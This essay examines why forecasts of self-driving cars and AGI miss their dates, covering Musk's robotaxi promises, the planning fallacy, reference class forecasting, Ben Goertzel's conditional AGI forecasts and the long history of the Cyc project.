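| April 2017 | A drive from California to New York with nobody touching the controls | December 2017 | Missed; Musk renewed the promise for 2019 and missed again |
| February 2019 | A driver can fall asleep and wake up at the destination | End of 2020 | Missed |
| April 2019 | A million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | Missed; about ten cars started paid trips in June 2025, with a safety monitor on board |
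| April 2025 | Sleeping passengers in many US cities | End of 2025 | Missed |
| April 2026 | Customers' own cars drive without supervision | Late 2026 at the earliest | Tesla now aims for spring 2027 |
| December 2026 | Teslas can drive themselves everywhere | 2027 | Not yet due |

Over eleven years, the date Musk promised has moved by about ten years. The results for 2019 come from Hudson Labs (2026), a financial research company that has collected 151 of Musk's Tesla predictions. PCWPlus' *Musk önvezető álma még mindig nagyon messze van*, a Hungarian report from June 2026, covers the dates he gave in April 2025 and April 2026. The newest date is from stol.it's *Musk*.

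Tesla has delivered part of what Musk promised, but later than he predicted and not in all the cars he said would have it. By October 2026 it had robotaxis in parts of six US metropolitan areas, and they had driven nearly two million miles without supervision, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. They mostly keep to slower roads, and in the San Francisco area state rules still require a safety driver. Customers' cars are to drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the robotaxi zones, which is far easier than driving on any road in any conditions. About four million older Teslas have computers that cannot drive them unsupervised, although many of their owners paid for that ability years ago. Meanwhile, Tesla's competitor Waymo was giving more than 500,000 rides a week in about a dozen US cities, according to trend's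 *Tesla*.

Hudson Labs counts the predictions that came true as well as the misses, so its list can be used to calculate an error rate. Of 44 settled predictions that Musk made between February 2019 and January 2022, 8 came true on time. Only 1 of the 11 about self-driving and robotaxis did, compared with 7 of the 33 on other subjects. The correct self-driving prediction was about the day Tesla would release a test version. With only 11 self-driving predictions, the difference in success rates could easily be chance.

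The scoring rules affect these figures. Musk said that Tesla should comfortably exceed 500,000 deliveries in 2020, and Hudson Labs marked this as a miss because the company delivered 499,550. He also gave three successive dates for a battery event that finally took place in September 2020, and these appear on the list as three misses. Under this method, a forecaster who keeps revising a date collects more misses than one who gives a date once and never updates it. The ten self-driving misses are also closer to one repeated mistake than to ten separate ones.

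Musk made some of his dates conditional on regulatory approval. In April 2020 he said that robotaxi functionality would be ready that year, subject to approval. Hudson Labs counted this as missed because the cars still needed human supervision, so approval was not the only thing lacking.

It is harder to establish whether Musk believed his dates. CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking* (2025) notes that many people think he lied to raise Tesla's share price, but argues that he was sincere. He did have a motive to lie, since he announced the million robotaxis at an event for Tesla's investors, as Dennin recounts in *Tesla Autonomy Day*. Investors later sued over his statements, and in 2024 a judge dismissed the case, accepting Tesla's argument that they were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. The ruling doesn't show whether he believed them.

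Musk has not always sounded more optimistic when investors wanted good news, either. *Tesla's driverless ambitions get regulatory reality check* (Huang, 2026) reports that he became noticeably more cautious about robotaxis in the summer of 2026, when Tesla's quarterly results fell short of market expectations. If he chose his dates only to please investors, he would have had every reason to offer an exciting one then. This is weak evidence of sincerity, because he may simply have expected trouble with regulators, and by December he was promising self-driving everywhere within about a year.

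### Reasons to give a late date

Other incentives push stated dates later. AI researchers have long worried about their reputation. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that the field had always been "on the border of respectability". By then many of his colleagues had seen early promises fail and funders withdraw. In 1984, when funding was plentiful again, McDermott chaired a panel on the danger that inflated expectations would end in an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest. He urged researchers to prevent one by disciplining themselves and educating the public. A researcher who took this advice might have kept quiet about an early date they believed in.

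The search that Muehlhauser examined found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all of which extrapolated trends in computing power. The lack of forecasts could mean that some researchers were hiding their optimism, or that they had learned how hard the problem was. Muehlhauser thinks the second is true of most of them.

An academic also risks more by predicting an early date than a late one. Her colleagues will remind her of a ten-year forecast that fails, but she will probably have retired before anyone can check a fifty-year one. Companies may sometimes prefer late dates too, for example to persuade a government that regulation can wait.

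People who expect AGI soon may also keep quiet because they fear the effect of saying so. In the online discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one commenter recalls a private talk in 2018 by people close to the funder Open Philanthropy. The speakers took early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they thought openness would persuade others that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. This is one person's recollection, and the speakers remain unnamed. If such secrecy was common, the public record from those years is missing early dates as well as late ones.

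### Telling incentives from beliefs

A forecaster who would gain from predicting an early date may still have predicted it for other reasons. Optimists and pessimists both have something to gain, so anyone who looks only at motives can dismiss whichever dates they dislike. A long run of misses doesn't prove dishonesty either, since either a sincere optimist or a cynical salesman could have made the forecasts in Musk's table.

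Better evidence would come from comparing what the same person tells different audiences. If a company's head promises investors a product next year while the internal schedule allows four years, the public date is not his real estimate. Spending can also reveal this, because a company that expects to run a million robotaxis next year should be hiring people to clean and repair them. But the two statements must be about the same thing. In January 2021, Musk forecast that Tesla's software would be more reliable than a human driver that year. By March, Tesla had told California's vehicle regulator that the software was not capable of autonomous driving. These statements are compatible, because Musk was predicting future performance and Tesla was describing the current software. An internal forecast for December 2021 would be much more informative.

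The timing of changes in forecasts could also help show whether incentives influence them. If founders predict earlier dates for AGI in the months before they raise money and later dates afterwards, with no technical news to explain either change, incentives are the likely cause. The same is probably true if people who leave a company and no longer own its shares predict later dates within weeks of leaving, since they are unlikely to have learned enough about AI in that time to explain the change.

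An even cleaner test would be an experiment that asks the staff of several AI companies when they expect a particular milestone. Researchers could randomly assign some to answer under their own names, for their employer and its investors to read, and others to answer anonymously, with a prize for accuracy. The milestones should be ones expected within a year or two, since a prize for predicting AGI might take decades to award. Any difference between the two groups' dates would measure how much incentives change what people say. It would not measure how much funders favour people who are sincerely overconfident, because those people would give the same early date in either group. If the anonymous answers also proved too early, the staff would be misjudging their own work even when rewarded for accuracy.

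## Why a project's own schedule tends to be too short

A researcher with no investors to please can still set a date that is far too early. People usually estimate how long a project will take by imagining how they will do it and adding up the time for each stage. The total leaves out problems they did not think of. A key colleague may leave, or two parts that worked separately may fail to work together. Leaving out each such problem seems reasonable because it may be unlikely, but a long project will probably run into several. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when one knows that similar projects ran late, the planning fallacy.

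### Evidence from student theses

Buehler, Griffin and Ross published the best-known test in 1994, in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They asked 37 psychology students finishing their theses how many days they would need, and how many they would need if everything went as well, or as badly, as it could.

| | Average, in days |
|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Students' prediction | 33.9 |
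| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only about 30% of the students finished their theses in the time they had predicted. The average thesis took 64% longer than the average prediction. It also took a week longer than the average worst-case prediction, perhaps because students who were asked for a worst case imagined a slower version of their original plan.

In further experiments, students who thought aloud while making predictions talked mostly about what they planned to do and seldom about how earlier work had gone. When they explained why they had been late before, they tended to blame outside causes that were unlikely to recur. The optimism disappeared when the experimenters told students to connect their past experience with their prediction. People who predicted how long someone else would take overestimated the time.

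Recent AI forecasts show a similar split. Most outsiders underestimated the pace of progress, but Todd found that AI company leaders overestimated it, and that what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. The comparison is uncontrolled, because the two groups were answering different questions and the leaders had commercial reasons to name early dates. A thesis is also much easier to plan than AGI, because thousands of students have written one. The experiments are good evidence that planners tend to predict dates that are too early, but they cannot show how far off an AGI researcher's dates will be.

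### How small risks of delay add up

A schedule can be too short even if the planner judges every stage well. Suppose that a project needs five stages, and that each has an 80% chance of finishing on time. If a delay in one stage makes a delay in another no more likely, the chance that all five finish on time is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or 33%. With ten stages it would be 11%. To be 80% sure of a five-stage schedule, the planner would need each stage to have about a 96% chance.

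The length of the delays matters too. Suppose a project has five consecutive stages, and each takes two years if it is on time and six if it is late. The planner adds up the most likely time for each stage, two years, and announces a total of ten.

| Late stages | Chance | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 10 years |
| One | 41% | 14 years |
| Two | 20% | 18 years |
| Three or more | 6% | 22 years or more |

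If a project has five stages in sequence, and each independently has an 80% chance of taking two years and a 20% chance of taking six, a schedule that allows two years per stage comes to ten years. That is the shortest time possible, and the median and the mean are both 14 years. Working on all the stages at once would shorten the project, but its schedule would still probably be too short. If five teams each built one component and nothing worked until all five were ready, the schedule would be two years, but there would be a 67% chance that at least one team was late and the project took six.

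Real delays often share a cause, such as a lack of money. In the extreme case, either all five stages are on time or all five are late. The chance of finishing in ten years then rises to 80%, but a late project takes 30 years, so the mean duration is still 14 years. Forgetting a stage is worse, because a project that needs a sixth stage of four years cannot finish in ten even if the five planned stages are all on time.

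Multiplying the probabilities of separate stages makes sense only for stages the project needs. A field with several routes to the same goal may reach it even if most of its projects fail, so a delay in one project is weak evidence about when another will succeed.

### Ben Goertzel's projects and dates

Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, has been trying to build it since the 1990s. His first AI company, Webmind, closed in 2001, and he continued the work at a new one, Novamente. In 2008 some of Novamente's software became the starting point for OpenCog, an open-source project. Hyperon, his current system, is a redesign of OpenCog that combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning.

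Goertzel recalls giving talks around 2007 called "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". He made the same claim in a 2010 essay and has given several more dates for AGI since.

| Stated | Time or date for human-level AI | Condition | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2007 | Ten years | "If we really, really try" | About 2017 |
| 2010 | Ten years | The same | 2020 |
| 2018 | Less than ten years | None stated | By 2028 |
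| 2020 | Five to seven years | "Reasonable funding" for his TrueAGI project | 2025–2027 |
| 2020 | Five to twenty years | None stated | 2025–2040 |
| 2024 | Three to eight years, most likely 2029 or 2030 | None stated | 2027–2032 |
| January 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | None stated | 2027–2028 |
| Spring 2026 | 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032 | None stated | 2027–2032 |

Robitzski (2018), in *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*, reported Goertzel's 2018 forecast from a conference in Prague. Goertzel also named 8 December 2026 there, but only as a joke about holding AGI back for his 60th birthday, so that date should not count. Both 2020 estimates come from a Forbes interview quoted in Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* The 2024 forecast comes from a summit in Panama, which Al-Sibai covered in *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive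 by 2027, Scientist Predicts*. The January date comes from Goertzel's own article, *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (2026), which also called AGI during 2026 "possible, not probable". He gave the latest date to the podcaster Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*.

Between 2007 and 2018, Goertzel's predicted date for AGI moved about eleven years later. Since then it has stayed fairly close to 2028, so his forecast horizon has shrunk from almost ten years to about three. His recent forecasts therefore don't fit the joke that AGI is always the same distance away. The change from January to spring 2026 is too small to interpret, especially since he was agreeing in the interview with a date someone else had proposed.

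His description of the remaining work has changed less than his dates. In Prague he said that the core algorithms already existed and that researchers needed to connect them in different ways. In 2026 he told Shapira that large language models needed other ideas alongside them, but that the AI field already had those ideas and mostly needed to integrate them. He may be right, and he points out that companies now surround their language models with a lot of other software. But integration is hard to schedule, because many problems appear only when somebody puts the parts together.

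A 2011 roadmap for OpenCog set out a series of developmental stages ending in "full-on human level AGI" in 2019–2021. In a January 2019 blog post on the state of the project, Linas Vepstas, one of its original developers, compared AGI research to astronomy, in which anyone can look at the sky through binoculars but important discoveries require something like the Hubble telescope.

A critic replied on an AGI mailing list that OpenCog's learning programs had never run on computers powerful enough for anything beyond toy problems. He added that the database meant to connect the components had scaled poorly, and that nobody had integrated it with them. Vepstas answered that they seemed to be "on the same wavelength", though his reply was too short to show whether he accepted every point. Goertzel thought the critic exaggerated the importance of hardware and underrated what better algorithms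 could do.

More money would have bought OpenCog faster computers. Goertzel's ten-year date depended on the money also making the components work together, which is much less certain.

### When a forecast depends on a condition

Goertzel's ten-year forecast was conditional on people trying hard enough. Shapira recalled Goertzel saying that AGI was possible in ten years, and suggested that he had been about a decade too early. Goertzel reminded him that the title included the condition. He said the human species "certainly didn't" try hard enough, because the people who controlled the money were not interested until ChatGPT appeared. On this account, the forecast has not been tested, so the absence of AGI in 2017 does not count as a miss.

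The students also blamed outside circumstances for their late assignments. But Goertzel put his condition in the title of the talk, ten years before the date passed, so it deserves more respect than an excuse thought of afterwards.

The forecast is weak because nobody can tell what would count as "really, really" trying. It specifies no sum of money or number of researchers. Goertzel says that humanity is trying now, with trillion-dollar companies working on AGI. If the ten years began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they will end in November 2032. But much of the money is going into large language models, and Goertzel doubts that scaling them up will be enough, so if 2032 passes without AGI, he could still say that the world had put its effort into the wrong approach.

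Goertzel's 2020 estimate of five to seven years is easier to check because it names the project that needed the money, but it doesn't say how much. If 2027 ends without AGI, the forecast will be a miss only if TrueAGI received "reasonable funding", and supporters and critics can disagree about what was reasonable. In the same interview, he said that deep neural networks would run out of steam fairly soon. That prediction did not depend on his funding, and six years later the networks are still improving quickly.

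A usable funding condition on a forecast would state an amount, a recipient and a deadline, for example "AGI within seven years if TrueAGI raises $100 million by the end of 2022". Somebody then has to record the condition with the forecast and check later whether it was met. If the money never came, the forecast is untested, so the forecaster should get neither blame nor credit. If untested forecasts earned credit, a forecaster could keep a clean record by attaching conditions that are unlikely to be met.

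Forecasters should also say how likely they think the condition is. Suppose that someone gives AGI a 60% chance within ten years with full funding and a 5% chance without it, and thinks there is a 20% chance of getting the money. The overall chance of AGI within ten years is

0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.16

A newspaper that left out the condition would report a 16% chance as 60%. Something like this may have happened to Goertzel. He says that in 2005 he agreed with Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI by 2029. This is consistent with his saying "ten years" in 2007 if 2017 was his forecast for a world that tried hard and 2029 was the date he actually expected. However, he recalled this about twenty years later, when 2029 had come to look like a good forecast.

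Goertzel also treats such dates as targets to work towards. He told Shapira that the message of his talks was that "we should be really trying". A team can sensibly aim for 2017 while believing that 2029 is more likely. But it is doubtful whether early targets speed up long projects. In *Finishing on Time* (2010), Buehler, Peetz and Griffin led people to predict earlier completion dates. This made them finish sooner when they could do the task in one sitting, but not when it took separate steps. Interviewers could avoid some confusion by asking researchers for both their target date and their median estimate.

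### Forecasting from similar projects

The standard remedy for the planning fallacy is to ask how long similar projects took. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes working in Israel with a team that was writing a school course on decision-making. Everyone privately estimated how long it would take to finish, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had needed seven to ten years, though his own estimate a few minutes earlier had been in the same range as everyone else's. The team carried on and took eight more years.

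The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg developed this idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects a set of comparable past projects and calculates how far each one exceeded its estimate. She then raises the new project's estimate by enough to cover a chosen share of those overruns. For example, if 80% of similar projects overran by less than 57%, adding 57% should give the new project about an 80% chance of staying within the new budget.

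Flyvbjerg has much evidence that planners need such a correction. In 2002 he and two colleagues published a study of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 28%, and 45% for railways. Cost estimates had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg suspects that many of the planners lied to get their projects approved, but the correction works whether an estimate was dishonest or just too optimistic. Projects often run late too. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 large projects met both their budget and their schedule.

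Comparing a project with a reference class of earlier ones improves estimates, but they can still be too low. In 2004 the planners of a tram line in Edinburgh expected it to cost £320 million, including an allowance for surprises. A comparison with earlier rail projects suggested that a budget of £400 million would have an 80% chance of covering the cost. The city's tram line opened in 2014, three years late, after costing £776 million, or about £630 million in 2004 prices.

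### Whether AGI has a reference class

Nobody has finished an AGI by a standard that everyone accepts, so the most obvious reference class, earlier attempts to build AGI, has no agreed completion times, unlike the reference class for tram lines. It includes Webmind, Novamente, OpenCog and Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense by hand. These attempts show that either AGI takes longer than they had or their methods do not lead to it, but a planner cannot use them to calculate how much to lengthen a new schedule.

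A forecaster can use a wider class instead, such as ambitious research programmes or technologies people once thought were close, but the results vary widely. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a 15-year plan and announced in 2003, two years early, that it had finished, although about 8% of the genome remained unread until 2022. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a detailed simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union later funded a large project he had proposed, which ended in 2023 without producing such a simulation. After a 1954 demonstration of machine translation, its organisers suggested that the problem might be solved in three to five years, but good general-purpose translation took about sixty.

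The genome researchers mainly had to scale up and improve a method that already worked, while the other two groups needed discoveries that nobody knew how to make. Someone who thinks AGI requires only more computing power will compare it with the genome project, and someone who thinks it needs new ideas will compare it with translation. People will therefore repeat much of their original disagreement when they choose a class. Choosing a class is still better than comparing schedules, because each side has to say which past cases it considers similar and why, and other people can check what happened in them.

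Suppose a forecaster's reference class for a proposed ten-year AGI project contains ten research programmes. Eight finished, after 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4 times their planned periods, and two never did. Half of the ten had finished by twice the planned time, so her median for the new project is 20 years, with a 20% chance that it never succeeds. If she had counted only the programmes that finished, her median would have been 18 years and her estimated chance of failure zero. Leaving out failures is a serious risk with past technologies, since people remember the ones that eventually worked.

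Ten programmes are too few for a firm conclusion, and AI may now be progressing faster than any of them did. She should use the result as a starting point, check how much it changes with a few other reference classes, and then adjust for what she knows about the new project. If her adjustments bring the date back to the project's own schedule, she is probably imagining a single path again.

Goertzel's current date relies less on his own plans than his earlier dates did. Kurzweil arrived at 2029 by extrapolating the growth of computing power, without assuming that any particular project would succeed. Goertzel told Shapira that the curves had "baked in" people's willingness to invest in a new technology, so the forecast did not need a separate condition that people would try hard. The forecast does assume that software will catch up once the hardware is powerful enough, and Goertzel has spent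 almost thirty years trying to write that software.

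## How Cyc outlived its missed dates

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 with a ten-year plan, and he was still working on it when he died in 2023. His team wrote down common sense by hand in a formal language that a computer could reason with. Lenat expected the computer to learn the rest by reading once it had enough. Liu's *Cyc* puts the total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, and finds no evidence that the result is generally intelligent. Yet Lenat's company, Cycorp, stayed in business, and he kept setting new dates for decades.

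### Why Lenat chose to write common sense by hand

Lenat's 1976 doctoral thesis described a program called AM, short for Automated Mathematician. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was that if a concept has very few examples, a slightly looser concept may be more interesting. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each one and carried out whichever scored highest. It reached the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unproved claim about primes. Its results then became trivial, and Lenat could revive it only briefly by adding heuristics.

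Lenat thought AM had stalled because it could not produce its own heuristics, so he wrote Eurisko, which could, though it eventually stalled too. In 1981 he used it to enter a tournament of the tabletop game Traveller, in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's winning fleet had 96, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Lenat won again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. But he had deleted bad heuristics and added better ones each morning, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the first victory.

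Lenat concluded that people avoid stalling by drawing analogies with everything else they know. A doctor, for example, might compare containing an infection to containing an invading army. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that people also learn this way, by connecting a new fact to similar things they already know, so a program that starts with very little will learn very little. The three researchers thought this also explained why expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules, broke down on cases their builders had not foreseen.

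Reading posed a similar problem. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. A reader needs to know something about police and demonstrators to see this, but the obvious way to get that knowledge is to read. Lenat proposed to solve this by entering enough knowledge by hand for reading to begin, which he called priming the pump.

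This diagnosis was plausible, but Lenat had not tested it, and a lack of general knowledge was only one possible reason AM and Eurisko had stalled. In 1984 the researchers Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained that his thesis described AM too vaguely for anyone to rebuild it, and he had not published the code. Lenat and John Seely Brown replied that AM had worked partly because it was written in Lisp. Small changes to a mathematical function in Lisp often gave another meaningful function, whereas small changes to a heuristic usually gave nonsense. Researchers with the code could have removed parts of AM one at a time to see which mattered.

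Cyc itself was to be the test of Lenat's diagnosis. Lenat and colleagues wrote that the test would come once Cyc had "a large enough accumulation of specific knowledge". If Cyc failed to learn at any given size, a supporter could therefore say that it was still too small.

### What was promised and what happened

Cyc's 1985 plan was to encode about 400 encyclopedia articles, one of each kind, by 1988. The team would then encode 30,000 by 1993, mostly by copying and editing the earlier ones. The team estimated that this would take 150 person-years, or seven and a half years for a staff of 20.

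| Stated | Expectation | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles encoded | 1993 | The team dropped the plan and encoded what encyclopedias leave unsaid |
| 1986 | Cyc will need at least 250,000 rules | No date | About a million by 1995, with Cyc still unfinished |
| 1990 | Enough knowledge for Cyc to start learning by reading | 1995 | Missed |
| 1989 | Nobody will want a computer without Cyc | About 2000 | Missed |
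| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for language understanding and machine learning | 2005 | Missed; in 2006 a Cyc program for turning English into logic was right about half the time |
| 1997–98 | A "generally intelligent artifact" | 2020 or 2025 | Missed |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions, with the public's help | 2007 | Missed; about 30 million by 2022 |
| 2001 | Cyc has learned everything that people collectively know | 2011 | Missed |
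| 2005 | Cyc underlies countless other programs | About 2025, if not later | Has not happened |
| 2016 | Cyc is done, apart from specialist knowledge | Already true | In commercial use, but with no sign of learning by itself |

An assertion is a single fact or rule. The expectations for 1995 come from Lenat's *CYC* (1995), and the claim that Cyc was done comes from MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). Liu gathered most of the others from old papers, talks and press reports. The figure of 250,000 rules comes from later accounts of the project, so Lenat's exact wording is uncertain.

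The 1995 result is the most damaging to Lenat's theory. He recalled that the original plan was to write a million axioms, or general assertions, by hand and have Cyc start learning from text in the mid-1990s. By 1995 his team had spent about 100 person-years and written roughly a million axioms, on schedule, but Cyc had not started learning from text. If the team had fallen behind on the axioms, the missed date would have been little evidence against the theory.

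Lenat wrote instead that Cyc was "moving toward the transition point" and that he had high hopes for the next ten years. He also recalled thinking in 1984 that the project had little chance of success. If his memory was accurate, he had become more optimistic during a decade that ended with a missed prediction. He had some reason to, because his team had solved many technical problems in building and searching a large store of knowledge. But solving them did not show that a larger store would enable a computer to read.

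Lenat's theory also implied that adding knowledge would become easier as Cyc grew. Up to 1995 the team entered about 10,000 assertions per person-year. The later totals imply that it added another 29 million in 1,900 person-years, or about 15,000 per person-year, so the rate rose by about half in 27 years. The comparison is rough because many staff were doing other work and the team may have changed how it counted assertions.

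Liu gets a better result for Cyc by estimating the cost per assertion, which fell from about $5 between 1990 and 2010 to $0.70 after 2015. Some of that saving may have come from customers whose business rules were already written down and easy to formalise. Even a sevenfold saving is far smaller than one would expect from a computer that learns by itself. Liu also found that the number of assertions doubled about every six years. At that rate Cyc would reach 100 million assertions in about 2032, 25 years later than Lenat predicted in 2001.

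Lenat thought the exact number of assertions was unimportant. One general rule that professions seldom overlap, plus a thousand exceptions such as "surgeons are doctors", can replace a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons". Cyc's 30 million assertions may therefore cover what would take many more specific rules to state. But if the count does not measure progress, the project needed another measure, such as the share of ordinary sentences that Cyc could interpret without help.

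### How the explanation changed while the goal stayed

In a 1970 essay, *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos described how scientists protect a theory from failed predictions. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails.

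Protecting the core can be sensible. When astronomers found that Uranus was off its predicted path, they kept Newton's law of gravity and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there. Astronomers tried the same explanation for Mercury, but nobody found the extra planet. This time the core was at fault, and Einstein's theory of gravity explained the orbit in 1915. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if its adjustments only explain away failures afterwards.

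Cyc's core claim was that a computer needs a large, hand-built store of explicit knowledge before it can learn much by itself. Lenat was willing to change other things. At first, his team gave every assertion a numerical certainty, but dozens of people were making up the numbers and the results became unmanageable. The team then treated most assertions as true by default and recorded which ones were likelier than others. It also tied assertions to contexts, because a statement such as "you can see people's noses, but not their hearts" is wrong during heart surgery. It replaced a simple language of objects and properties with a form of predicate logic, which can express statements such as "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize".

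These were good repairs, and some led to working prototypes. One prototype searched personnel records for impossible entries, such as employees hired before they were born. By Lakatos's standard, this counts in Cyc's favour. But the programme's central prediction was that Cyc would learn by reading, and Lenat kept moving the predicted date.

The amount of knowledge Lenat thought necessary also changed. The plan he recalled in 1995 called for a million axioms, but a 1991 magazine report put the break-even point at ten million facts. In 2001 he said Cyc would match a typical person at 100 million. In 2015, with about 15 million assertions entered, he said the pump was 95% primed. These figures may describe slightly different thresholds, but no failure at any of them led Lenat to conclude that the problem was something other than a lack of knowledge.

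By 2023 the explanation had changed more fundamentally. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat's last paper, that chatbots often handled ordinary language better than Cyc did. Liu takes the paper to mean that weak language understanding was the last thing keeping Cyc from learning by reading. Language understanding, which in 1984 was supposed to follow from having enough knowledge, had become a missing part that somebody else would have to supply.

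The strongest evidence against the core came from outside the project. Lenat had written that statistics "do not resolve such questions" as who feared violence. Pairs of sentences that raise such questions later became a standard test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that by 2019, language models that had learned from text, without a hand-built store of common sense, were getting over 90% of them right. Marcus, who co-wrote the paper, does not accept that a high score proves common sense. His objection to the test is reasonable, but the scores still contradict Lenat's claim that a computer could not answer such questions by learning statistically from text.

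### Income that did not depend on AGI

An ordinary research project would probably have lost its funding after 1995. MCC, a consortium of American technology companies formed in response to a large Japanese computing programme, paid for Cyc's first decade. Lenat then turned the project into a company, Cycorp. By 2005 about half of its revenue came from government agencies and the rest from businesses. It had no debts and its employees owned all the shares, so no outside investor could close it for missing a date.

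Cycorp's customers did not need AGI. The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to find patients for medical studies. A doctor could type a request for patients who had developed an infection after a particular heart operation, then choose among the program's interpretations of the request. Cyc searched the records and listed the reasons for selecting each patient. MIT Technology Review also describes work for financial firms, in which Cyc flagged a possible case of insider trading. It had found from an old organisation chart that two people once sat next to each other, and it applied a common-sense rule that people who sit together know each other.

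This work shows that Cyc was useful, but it is little evidence of whether Cyc was approaching AGI. A program can fulfill a contract to search medical records without ever learning to read a newspaper. In 1993 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha listed better database access and smarter spreadsheets as "short-term" uses, and more than twenty years later Cycorp was still selling much the same kind of thing.

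Commercial work also made it easier to call the project finished. In 2016 Lenat cited "the doneness of Cyc" to explain the decision to sell it more widely, and said most of what remained to be added concerned special fields such as finance or cancer medicine. By then "done" meant that the general knowledge base was ready for customers. The original plan had a third stage, in which Cyc would learn from text and eventually run its own experiments, and by that standard the project was about twenty years late.

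Lenat knew that paying customers could divert the company from its goal. In 2005 he estimated that perhaps half of its funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go. The other half still paid salaries, so the project could survive for decades while much of its staff worked on other things.

### Few outside tests

Customers could judge whether Cyc solved their own problems, but researchers had little evidence to judge it by. Ernest Davis and Marcus, who both favour explicit knowledge in AI, reported in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. Some organisations had tested Cyc but kept the results private. A year later, Davis suggested that Cycorp design its own public test, as IBM had done when its Watson system competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He thought even a task of Cycorp's choosing would be much better than nothing.

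In 2001 Cycorp announced OpenCyc, a free version containing part of the knowledge base. It withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, saying people were mistaking the fragment for Cyc itself. A version for researchers closed about two years later. The company had trade secrets to protect, but its restrictions meant outsiders could at first test only part of the system, and later none of it.

One exception was Project Halo, a competition funded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Three teams encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook, and their programs answered questions like those in an advanced high-school exam. *Project Halo: Towards a Digital Aristotle* (Friedland et al., 2004) reported that Cycorp's program scored lowest. This was only a partial test of Cyc, because chemistry is not common sense. But Cyc's general knowledge was supposed to make new subjects easier to add, and here it gave no visible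 advantage over two systems that had much less of it.

Without regular tests, a project's leaders have to rely on demonstrations by their own staff. People who said they had worked at Cycorp wrote anonymously on Hacker News that programmers sometimes hand-coded an answer just before a demonstration, and that Lenat then believed Cyc had derived it by general reasoning. Nobody has confirmed this. A yearly score on questions the staff had never seen would have shown whether Cyc could answer without such help, and whether adding assertions was improving its common sense. The Winograd test has existed since 2011, and Lenat often used sentences of that kind to argue for Cyc, but Liu found no published score.

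### Psychological explanations

The standard psychological account of belief after a failed prediction comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who said aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and that a flying saucer would rescue the believers. When neither came, Martin announced that the group's faith had saved the world. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then began seeking converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Members had given up jobs and possessions for the prophecy, so winning new followers was easier to bear than admitting they had been wrong.

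Later research has seriously undermined this account. Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed archives to show that the group had been seeking converts well before the flood was due. When the flood didn't come, Martin recanted, and the group soon broke up. Kelly also found that the researchers had influenced the group they were observing by inventing psychic messages and, in Riecken's case, posing as a spiritual authority. So in the best-known case cited as evidence that a failed prophecy strengthens belief, people seem to have given up the belief fairly quickly.

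Cyc would have been a poor match for Festinger's theory anyway. Martin's followers expected one event on one night, and anyone could see that it had not happened. Lenat's dates passed over years in which Cyc was growing and some of its programs were working, so he could think of a missed date as a delay.

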